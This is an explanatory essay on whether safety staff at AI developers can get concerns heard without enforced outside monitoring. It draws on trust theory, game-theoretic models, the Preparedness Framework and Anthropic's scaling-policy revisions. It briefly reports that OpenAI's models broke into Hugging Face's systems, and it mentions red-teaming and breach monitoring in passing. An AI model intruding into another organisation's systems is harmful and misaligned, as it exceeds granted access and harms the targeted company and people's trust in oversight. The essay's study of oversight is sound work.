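# Whether AI developers' safety staff can raise concerns without enforced monitoring

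## What safety staff do and what they depend on

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train large AI models and sell access to them. The biggest developers employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's own models. They test models before release, often before anyone outside knows that a model exists, so they tend to see evidence of danger first. The managers they would have to warn control their teams' budgets, pay and careers, and are also responsible for revenue and launch dates.

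A concern is an employee's claim that a model, a plan or a practice carries a risk the company is not handling properly. Such claims drew wide attention in 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and researchers at several developers publicly called for a slower pace. One proposed remedy is monitoring by an outside body that a company cannot refuse. Whether staff can get a concern heard without such monitoring depends first on the work they do and what their employer can give them or take away.

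### The work

Much of the job is evaluation, or testing what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, calls for automated tests on every model it covers before deployment. It adds "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, to check the automated results. Evaluators use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The policy treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since better tools may later draw out more.

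Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to make it misbehave. Outsiders can share this work. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 external testers access to successive versions of the model over several months, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Alignment researchers work on the more open-ended task of building models that reliably do what people intend. Other teams watch models already in use. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write usage policies, monitor behaviour, act against violations and share what they learn with colleagues working on earlier stages of development.

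Safety staff also investigate incidents. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European Union law, a possible incident can come to light through automated monitoring, a user's complaint, a regulator, the press or an employee who escalates it. Response teams then look for the root cause and the extent of the harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a time limit that OpenAI set for part of this work in August 2026. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This lets them stop models running inside the company, but it doesn't give anyone a say over release.

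Safety staff advise on model releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that some of this scrutiny should come earlier. Under its proposal, a developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

### One finding, from test to decision

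Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI finds that a new model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, that result suggests "High" capability, and the company promises not to deploy a model at that level without sufficient safeguards.

1. The evaluation results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read them. Staff control what the report contains. They do not decide what it means.
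2. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal leaders from several departments, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" here, so a test score alone does not settle the matter.
3. If the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out how the harm could happen, what protections exist, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.
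4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go or no-go decision and may accept the remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information, and the board may reverse it.

Nobody below the chief executive or their delegate holds a veto. Company leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the text's explicit terms. After step 1, our evaluator keeps two options that any employee has. One is to ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. The other is to report a suspected violation of the framework through the company's channel for raising concerns.

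The procedure may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

At other developers, an outsider often cannot trace the path at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Because the study graded documents, a company with good practices but little documentation would score badly. But an employee with a concern also has to rely on the documents, at least until someone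 explains how the company works in practice.

### What management controls

Safety staff depend on management for at least seven things: computing power, headcount, access to models, pay and equity, promotion, permission to publish, and the continued existence of their team. Management's control over each of these can discourage staff from raising concerns, even if nobody orders them to stay silent. The analysis below is based on who has this control and does not measure how often anyone has used it that way.

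The most basic thing safety staff depend on is computing power. Safety experiments compete with product training for the same chips, so a team that must ask for more next month has a reason to soften its objections this month. The best-known promise of computing power for safety is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of what it had then secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI tightened security in August 2026, many research workloads had to wait for their environments to meet the new standard, and management gave priority to safety and alignment work. The new monitoring also added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, so granting a safety team's request can increase the computing power other teams need.

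Headcount has an earlier effect, on what staff notice in the first place. A team too small to run a test never gets the result it would have warned about, and nobody experiences this as suppression. Access to models has a similar effect. OpenAI restricts unreleased models to authorised personnel and regularly reviews who has access, for good security reasons. But an employee who loses access also loses the evidence, and may be unable to tell whether the decision was made for security or as punishment.

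Equity gives staff a personal stake in the launch date. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning stock-market listings within a year, according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times carried in September 2026. An employee whose savings are in company shares bears part of the financial cost of any delay he or she asks for, and knows this without a manager mentioning it.

Promotion depends on a reputation for good judgement, which raising a warning can damage. Colleagues remember who raised a false alarm, but when a warning is right and the company fixes the problem, the person who gave it has little to show for it because nothing went wrong. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the same reporters that people in the field had long feared looking "too alarmist, too extreme". He has an interest in saying so, but these incentives would produce the fear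 he describes.

Researchers build their careers on papers, and the company can refuse to clear a paper for publication. A researcher who wants the next paper approved may understate a bad result in the current one. If the company keeps a result internal, outside experts cannot check it, and an employee who raises the concern alone has no published finding to cite.

Finally, management can merge, move or close a team. This may be the hardest pressure to see, because a team leader can give way to it for decent reasons, and outsiders can't tell a dropped concern from the absence of one. For example, a leader might drop one concern now so that the team still exists to raise a worse one next year.

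### Ways to object

Voice means telling someone with power about a problem, and silence means withholding what one knows or suspects. Voice can take quite different forms, and an employee who has used one may not have used the others.

An informal objection can be a remark in a meeting, a message to a manager, or a direct appeal to an executive. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, some AI workers urged top executives at their companies to pause development, The Irish Times reported. Many also talked among themselves in encrypted chats and at private dinners, but such talk counts as raising a concern only if it reaches someone with the power to act. An informal objection is quick and easy to make, but it may leave no record and nobody may be required to answer it.

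A formal internal report goes through a channel the company has set up, and it creates a record. Under the OpenAI framework, the company also promises to track the report, investigate it and correct what proves to be wrong. An internal report still leaves the company to investigate itself. A report to a regulator goes to a public authority, which may lack the powers or expertise to pursue it. A public statement, such as Coxon's, makes the concern public immediately. One Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's statement in a group chat, "It's just public-facing now," which suggests that the same view had circulated inside the company for some time.

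Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, either through a formal internal channel or outside the company. An informal complaint to a manager therefore does not count. A researcher's public estimate of the overall odds of catastrophe is a borderline case because it does not identify a specific failing that anyone could correct.

Retaliation is harm, from lost projects to dismissal, done to an employee for raising a concern. The main difficulty is showing that the concern caused the harm, since every lever in the previous section also has ordinary business uses. The two sides can also give incompatible accounts of the same event, as OpenAI and three safety researchers did when it dismissed them in autumn 2026 (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* gives both accounts).

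### Arrangements for getting information out

People outside safety staff's chain of command can learn what the staff know through three arrangements. These differ in who may look, who may refuse, and what happens after a breach.

| Arrangement | Who may look | Who may refuse | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation: steps a company takes by choice and can withdraw | Outsiders whom the company invites, within agreed limits | The company | Mainly bad publicity, or a contract dispute |
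| Protected speech: legal protection for employees who report | Nobody gains a right to inspect; employees pass on what they already know | The employee, who may stay silent | A legal claim or penalty, usually after the harm |
| Enforced monitoring: inspection by a body the company cannot refuse | An inspector with access to records and staff | Nobody at the company | A penalty for the breach, and for obstruction |

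OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside assessors show how far the first arrangement can go. The assessors get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms published by one of the four, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. These terms are serious, but they let OpenAI decide whether its employees' statements can be used as evidence without independent confirmation.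 The blogger argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

California's SB 53 attaches a penalty to a voluntary promise by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety policy, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The promise becomes enforced monitoring only if someone can also access the records that would reveal a violation.

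The arrangements are also compatible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It presented whistleblower protection and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators as ways to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

### The question, and some arithmetic

Staff at AI developers can object, and some do so loudly. It is harder to say whether, without enforced monitoring, voluntary cooperation and protected speech can reliably ensure that when an employee notices a danger, their well-founded concern reaches decision-makers and is properly taken into account, even when that causes delays or costs the company money.

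For that to happen, someone must notice the danger and speak up. A person with power over the decision must hear the warning at close to its original strength, and must then change the plan or have a good reason not to, since some concerns are mistaken.

If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41). These figures are hypothetical, but they show how a system can lose most of its warnings even when no single step is very weak. Perfecting only one step raises the total to just 51%. For the whole chain to work 80% of the time, each step would have to work about 95% of the time.

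Having more employees who could raise a concern makes some steps more likely to succeed, but not all. Suppose three employees each have a 64% chance of both noticing a problem and speaking up (0.8 × 0.8). If they act independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 95%. But if every warning goes to the same recipient, the last two steps are no more likely to succeed, so the chance that all the steps succeed is only about 61%.

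Independence is also the assumption most likely to fail. Three colleagues who have the same manager and own shares in the same company may well all stay quiet for the same reason. The steps also affect each other. An employee who saw the last warning lead to no action has less reason to give another, so a failure to act this year can lower the odds that anyone speaks up next year.

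## When it is reasonable to trust an organisation

An employee who raises a concern gives managers information they could suppress, and perhaps a reason to see the employee as difficult. Without enforced monitoring, no outsider can make the managers show how they responded, so the employee has to trust them or stay quiet. Writers on trust disagree about what trusting someone involves, and the account a safety researcher accepts will affect what evidence they look for.

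### What trust is

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to monitor or control that party. It distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, the qualities that justify trust, which it divides into ability, benevolence and integrity. Psych Safety's summary of the paper defines ability as competence in a specific domain, benevolence as the other party's perceived wish to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity as adherence to principles that person finds acceptable.

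A manager can have some of these qualities and lack others. Suppose a head of research understands a bad test result and cares about the career of the researcher who found it, but loosens a launch criterion the week before the launch. That manager falls short only on integrity. Safety staff also need a broader kind of benevolence from managers than most employees do. A researcher who reports that a model could help someone build a weapon mainly needs managers to care about strangers, and managers can be generous to their own team without doing that.

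In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by InterPARES Trust, the political theorist Russell Hardin says we trust someone because that person values the relationship with us and so has a selfish reason to take our interests into account. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest". On his account, the researcher should ask what management would lose if the relationship ended. One of only four people who can run a certain test has good reason to trust management, unlike someone the company could replace in a month, however friendly the manager.

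Some scholars argue that relying on others because you know their incentives or have power over them isn't trust. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* rejects that view as too simple, but it partly applies here. If management listens only because safety staff could resign together, the staff's influence depends on leverage they lose once the company can automate their work or hire replacements.

In her 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier started from the fact that nobody can personally guard everything they care about. One of her examples is a stamp collection, which its owner must sometimes leave with someone else. Whoever looks after it has some discretion, and therefore the power to do harm. For Baier, trust means accepting that vulnerability because one doesn't expect ill will.

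Baier also proposed testing whether a trusting relationship is decent by asking whether it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. A company that relies on its researchers' judgement could tell them so, but one that relies on their unvested shares to keep them quiet would weaken their trust by admitting it.

According to *Baier's Hume*, Baier thought trust could give way to constant checking, or grow until people dared not check at all for fear of giving offence. Both could plausibly happen at an AI developer. Staff who joined for a shared mission may hear a request for an audit as an accusation, and some experiments have found that control drives out goodwill.

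### Trust in a manager and trust in an institution

Most philosophical writing on trust concerns trust between people, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dominant paradigm. A researcher may have excellent grounds for trusting a manager in this way, for example, if they have worked together for years and the manager has always taken bad news well. But those grounds disappear when the manager changes jobs.

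Trust in a company has to rest on something that remains when people leave. *Organizational Trust* defines it as positive expectations about the intentions and behaviour of many members of an organisation, based on their roles, relationships, experiences and interdependencies. Of these, roles last longest. One way to judge them is to imagine a stranger taking over the manager's job and ask what would still protect a warning. A written report that a board member has already received would help, as would a budget that the new manager cannot cut, but the previous manager's habit of listening would not. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an intermediate case. The group is permanent, but its members serve one-year terms, so a researcher cannot rely for long on confidence in the current members.

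Even with good rules, employees still need to trust the people who handle their reports. That is one reason psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or ridicule, can differ between two teams under the same policy. But rules can change how employees see their managers. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months and found that trust in top management rose after the company introduced an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable. Perceptions of managers' ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link. The study was a quasi-experiment, without full random assignment, and improving an appraisal system is very different from handling a warning that delays a launch. Still, a developer would hope for roughly the same effect from a good reporting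 channel.

### How much trust is enough

The sociologist Diego Gambetta treated trust as a probability. In the definition that *The practice of trust* quotes, to trust someone is to think it likely enough that he will act helpfully, or at least harmlessly, for cooperation to be worth considering. James Coleman, another sociologist, worked out how likely is likely enough in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). Let p be the chance that the other party honours the trust, G the gain if so, and L the loss if not. Trusting beats not trusting when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

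pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(G + L).

Suppose a warning that managers honour is worth 1 to a researcher (G = 1), because the company fixes the problem and the researcher gets modest credit. If managers ignore the warning and hold it against the researcher, the researcher loses 4 (L = 4). Trusting the organisation is then reasonable only if p, the probability that managers honour the warning, is above 4/5, or 80%. A 75% chance of a fair hearing is not enough, even though most warnings would go well.

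Legal protection that cut the loss from 4 to 2 would lower the threshold to about 0.67 without making management any more trustworthy. Conscience also lowers the threshold. The basic formula includes no loss from staying silent, but a researcher who believes people may get hurt will feel one. If that loss is c, the condition becomes p > (L − c)/(G + L). With L still at 4 and c = 1, the researcher speaks up whenever p is above 0.6. Differences in conscience may partly explain why some safety staff object loudly while colleagues with the same information and the same manager say nothing.

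The threshold for trust is much higher for people outside the company. If they gain 1 by relying on a developer's word when it is true and lose 99 when it is false, they should rely on it only if p, the probability that it is true, is above 0.99. An employee can therefore reasonably trust a company even when the public needs outside checks on it.

A researcher has to estimate p, usually from how the company treated earlier warnings. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from a short record, puts the chance of another success after n successes and no failures at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the company acted on all four earlier warnings, the estimate is 5/6, or about 0.83, which is just enough for our researcher to speak. But the rule assumes that the fifth warning resembles the first four. If those were easy to act on and this one is hard, the record may be close to useless for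 estimating p.

### Promises that repetition keeps

Managers may be more likely to honour trust if they will need it again. Economists call an informal agreement a relational contract when no court could enforce it and the parties keep it because the future relationship is worth more to them than the gain from breaking it. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy applied the idea to delegation in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). A boss can promise to let a subordinate's decision stand but can still overrule it, so the subordinate has authority only as long as the boss keeps the promise. A safety team would be in the same position if a chief executive had promised never to overrule it.

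A simple model shows how long such a promise can last. Suppose staff candour is worth v to the company in every period, because staff report faults early and in full. In any period management can honour the warnings it receives, or it can ignore one for a one-time gain g, such as the revenue from launching on schedule. If it ignores one, staff stop speaking up and the company loses v in every later period. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight management gives to the next period compared with the present one. The lost candour is then worth

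dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d).

Management honours warnings as long as g, the gain it gives up by keeping its word, is no larger than this sum. With v = 1, the limit is nine periods' worth of candour for a patient management (d = 0.9) but only one period's worth for an impatient management (d = 0.5).

Those limits assume that all the staff find out when a warning is ignored and then stay silent permanently. As the table shows, both assumptions make management's promise look more credible than it otherwise would.

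| Circumstances, with v = 1 | Largest one-time gain management will give up |
|---|---|
| d = 0.9, staff always find out, silence is permanent | 9 |
| d = 0.9, staff find out half the time | 4.5 |
| d = 0.9, staff always find out but speak up again after four periods | about 3.1 |
| d = 0.5, staff always find out, silence is permanent | 1 |

Keeping warnings confidential may be justified, but it makes it harder for staff to find out what happened to a colleague's warning. When an organisation hires rapidly, many of its staff will have joined too recently to have seen it break a promise.

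The model also explains why a good record can mislead. Warnings differ in what they cost to honour. With a limit of 9, management will accept a week's delay that costs 2 and refuse to cancel a model at a cost of 20. Staff might watch the company honour a dozen warnings of the cheaper kind and conclude that it listens, when all they have learned is that the limit is at least 2. I would expect the most dangerous findings to be among the most expensive to act on, because they tend to concern the most capable models. (They are not always. Some serious problems have cheap fixes.)

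David Kreps used a related argument in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) to explain how a firm can be trustworthy even though the people who run it change. An owner who is about to leave still gains from keeping the firm's promises if a buyer will pay more for a firm with a good reputation. The argument depends on outsiders being able to see whether the firm kept its word, as hotel guests can see whether their rooms are clean. Investors usually can't see whether an AI developer listened to its evaluators, so a reputation for listening may add nothing to the price of the company.

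### Competition and a share listing

Competition most directly raises g. If a month's delay would permanently lose customers to a rival, management gains more by ignoring the warning that would cause it. Competition can also lower d. An executive who thinks the race will be settled within two years, or that the company might not survive falling behind, has little reason to protect relationships for the fifth year. In the model, a drop in d from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the limit from 9 to 4, so a fairly small loss of patience can lead management to break a promise even when the temptation hasn't grown.

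Competition for researchers, however, gives developers a reason to listen to their safety staff. Staff whom rivals want to hire can leave as well as fall silent, so a developer has more to lose by ignoring them.

Before the share listings that OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning, g probably rises sharply for a while, because bad news in the month of the sale would cost founders and employees a great deal of money. The effect on d afterwards is less clear. Quarterly reporting rewards speed, but a share price should also reflect profits expected many years ahead, and new capital makes the company more likely to survive to earn them. The promise can weaken even if investors care about the long term, because they can see a late launch but not an ignored warning.

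These inferences come from the model and don't rest on measurements of d or g at any developer. The best evidence that competition can weaken a safety promise comes from Anthropic, which cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when it loosened one in February 2026, as Firstpost reported.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The wording quoted by PC Gamer required the company to pause training temporarily if the growth of its models outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

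The pledge always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on the way to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

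Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general pledge. The company kept its existing safeguards but moved the more demanding ones into industry-wide recommendations, saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept a narrower promise to delay, which applies if it has, or is about to have, a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company also promised that, if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show their models of this kind are safe, it will delay its own until it matches them. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but staff can't base plans on that freedom as they could on a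 promise.

The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a large laboratory trial did not clearly show that it was high. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for more advanced models. It cited a RAND report that calls the strictest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

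Williams and Freund report another reason, which directly concerns safety staff. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. An evaluator with a borderline result would have had to ask colleagues to accept a finding that could force the company to pause. A strict pledge can therefore make it harder to raise a warning, because accepting the warning would commit the company to costly measures.

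Critics mostly accepted that the old policy was unworkable, but complained that people had acted in reliance on it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change before the pledge came due, but argued that it had broken promises and made later coordination harder. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic who thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that the purpose of a commitment is to let others rely on it when conditions are bad. He added that Anthropic and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation.

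Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded part of this. He wrote that many staff statements in 2023 and 2024, including some of his own, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. But he disputed that there had been a secret reversal, because staff could see early discussion of the new approach from January 2025. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that it had made a U-turn.

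The repeated-game model fits the case reasonably well. Anthropic kept its promise while doing so was affordable, putting the safeguards for the first demanding threshold in place in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. It revised the promise before the much more expensive levels came due. But the events also fit the company's own account that a lone pause would have made the world less safe, and one case can't show which explanation is right. Either way, I think the critics are right about reliance. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of the pledge, or who counted on it to give a bad test result some weight, lost that protection for reasons outside their control.

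The revision also shows the limits of trusting an institution over a manager, because Anthropic changed the policy through its own procedures, not through an executive quietly breaking his word. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees it, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic had issued several more versions by 8 July, the date on its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Developers' pledges to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to models, records and staff, carry the same risk for as long as the companies can revise them.

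### Repairing trust after a breach

Experiments suggest that the best way to repair trust depends on what people think went wrong. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the fault looked like a lack of competence, but denial worked better when it looked like a lack of integrity, apparently because an apology confirms the bad character that people already suspect. This does not justify denying a real fault, and the same researchers found that denial backfired when evidence of guilt came out later.

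Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues (2006) had people play a trust game for money over several rounds. Trust recovered after selfish behaviour if the other player then acted well round after round, and a promise to change sped this up. If that player had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even with an apology, a promise and a run of good behaviour. The study involved strangers over a short time, so it can only suggest how an employee might judge an employer after years.

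The disagreement about Anthropic is partly over whether it failed in ability or in integrity. Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, said that the company had misjudged what the political environment would look like by now, which is a failure of ability. Habryka described assurances that staff gave repeatedly and the company benefited from, which looks more like a failure of integrity. People who accept Bowman's description have reason to give the new policy a fair trial, while those who accept Habryka's will want evidence that does not depend on the company's word.

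Some of Anthropic's new arrangements could give people a little more reason to trust it. The company now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. Staff with regular clearance see the unredacted version and can object if the public one misleads, so more people would notice a broken promise. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report and must approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the revision and later warmed to it, but they still describe the system as largely self-reporting. They think the company can rebuild trust only by following through. thezvi set a harder test, promising to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period in a way that seriously hurts the company.

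## Why employees speak up or stay silent

An employee can trust a manager not to punish them for raising a concern and still expect the manager to ignore it. The condition for trust in the previous section does not separate these expectations, because it used one probability for both a fair hearing and fair treatment.

A model of the choice to speak needs a separate term for each. Let p now stand for the chance that speaking changes the decision, B for the value of that change to the speaker, r for the chance of retaliation, and C for what retaliation would cost the speaker. An employee speaks when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

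pB > rC.

Suppose a researcher thinks a warning has a 5% chance of changing a launch, and she values that change at 100. She thinks speaking up also carries a 10% chance of retaliation, and she puts the harm from that at 60. She therefore expects to gain 5 and lose 6 by speaking up, so she stays silent. Halving the chance of retaliation or doubling the chance of changing the launch would lead her to speak up.

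| Circumstances | Expected gain, pB | Expected loss, rC | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05, r = 0.1 | 5 | 6 | Silence |
| r halved to 0.05 | 5 | 3 | Speaks |
| p doubled to 0.1 | 10 | 6 | Speaks |

Legal protection or an anonymous channel can lower r, the chance of retaliation, but p rises only if warnings start to affect decisions. Protection also does little for someone who thinks a warning is very unlikely to change anything. If p is 0.01, the expected gain is 1, and the researcher will speak only if she thinks the chance of retaliation is below 1/60, or about 1.7%.

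B depends on what the speaker cares about. A researcher who believes a launch could kill people might put B at 10,000, and for her even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the decision is worth the risk (10 against 6). The model leaves few explanations for why people who profess great alarm still say nothing. They may think speaking would change almost nothing, have more to lose than outsiders realise, or be less alarmed than they claim.

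### When several people know

Several colleagues often see the same bad test result, and each can hope that another will report it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game with this structure. One volunteer can provide something the whole group wants but ends up worse off than the others, and if nobody volunteers, everyone loses. Diekmann connected the game to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described in 1968.

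Suppose n people witness a problem that a single report is sure to fix. Each witness gains B if anyone reports, and anyone who reports loses c.

1. A witness who speaks gets B − c, whatever the others do.
2. A witness who stays silent gets B unless all the others stay silent too. If each witness stays silent with probability q, the other n − 1 all do so with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so silence is worth B(1 − qⁿ⁻¹).
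3. In an equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, speaking and silence must be worth the same. Otherwise all the witnesses would make the same choice, and each would then do better by switching. Setting the two values equal gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/B.
4. Nobody speaks with probability qⁿ, which is (c/B) raised to the power n/(n − 1).

If the cost is 20% of the benefit, the chance that nobody speaks is 4% with two witnesses and about 17% with ten. This follows from step 3. In a group of any size, each witness must face a 20% chance that all the others stay silent, because at that chance speaking is just worthwhile. Nobody speaks only if that witness stays silent too, so the 20% is multiplied by the chance that one witness stays silent. That chance is 20% in a pair, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and about 84% in a group of ten, which gives 0.2 × 0.84 ≈ 0.17.

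This weakens the first section's estimate that three employees acting independently had a 95% chance of producing at least one warning, because it assumed that people are as likely to speak up in a group as alone.

Real people don't follow the equations closely. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once, in groups of three to about 100, at two levels of cost. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and individuals did not become steadily less willing to volunteer as groups grew. *Let George Do It*, which studies the same game, also points out that many large groups have overcome the temptation to free-ride. The 17% is therefore a poor forecast for a ten-person evaluation team, though people are still tempted to wait for a colleague to act. A developer can remove much of that temptation by making one named person responsible for reporting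 each result.

### What people keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Another 27% could speak only to certain people or about certain issues, and most of this group felt able to discuss their own tasks but not wider organisational problems. An evaluator in that position might report a failed test but not question the launch date.

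The subject people most often avoided was the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%). Problems with how the organisation worked came next (35%), then pay (27.5%) and disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5%). One in five had kept quiet about an ethical or fairness issue. The interviewees gave several kinds of reason, and many gave more than one:

| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 interviewees |
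|---|---|
| Being labelled, for example as a troublemaker | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking would make no difference | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |

The numbers of interviewees who cited futility and retaliation differed by one person in a sample of 40, which is too small a difference to show which matters more. The interviewees were also part-time MBA students at one university, and people with career ambitions may be unusually careful about speaking up. Still, retaliation in the usual sense was the fourth most common reason for silence. A safety researcher who knows that the company would never dismiss her for a warning could still have most of the other reasons to stay silent.

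Milliken and colleagues speculated about how being labeled a troublemaker might harm an employee. Coworkers might hear her next question as more trouble, leave her out of discussions and help her less. Her work would then suffer, which would seem to confirm the label. This would hurt a safety evaluator badly, because she needs engineers on other teams to explain their systems. It would also be hard to prove as retaliation, because it could happen without any manager deciding on it.

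Employees' fear of speaking up has some basis in how managers judge them. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Ethan Burris, 2012) found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those whose suggestions supported it.

Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had never been punished themselves but had learned to be cautious by watching what happened to someone else. Fear can also make people recall bad outcomes more easily than good ones, so employees may overestimate r. Because they act on their estimate, they can stay silent even at a company that has never punished anyone, if the company gives them no reason to revise it.

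### Fear and futility

Most research on how fear affects whether employees speak up uses the idea of psychological safety. Amy Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors. She later distinguished psychological safety from trust. An employee who trusts a manager gives the manager the benefit of the doubt, while an employee who feels psychologically safe expects to receive it.

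*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. Eight correlations, covering 4,758 people, linked psychological safety to speaking up, and their average was 0.31 after correction for measurement error. Differences in psychological safety therefore statistically account for about a tenth (0.31 squared) of the variation in how much people speak up. The correlation with sharing information in general was higher, at 0.52.

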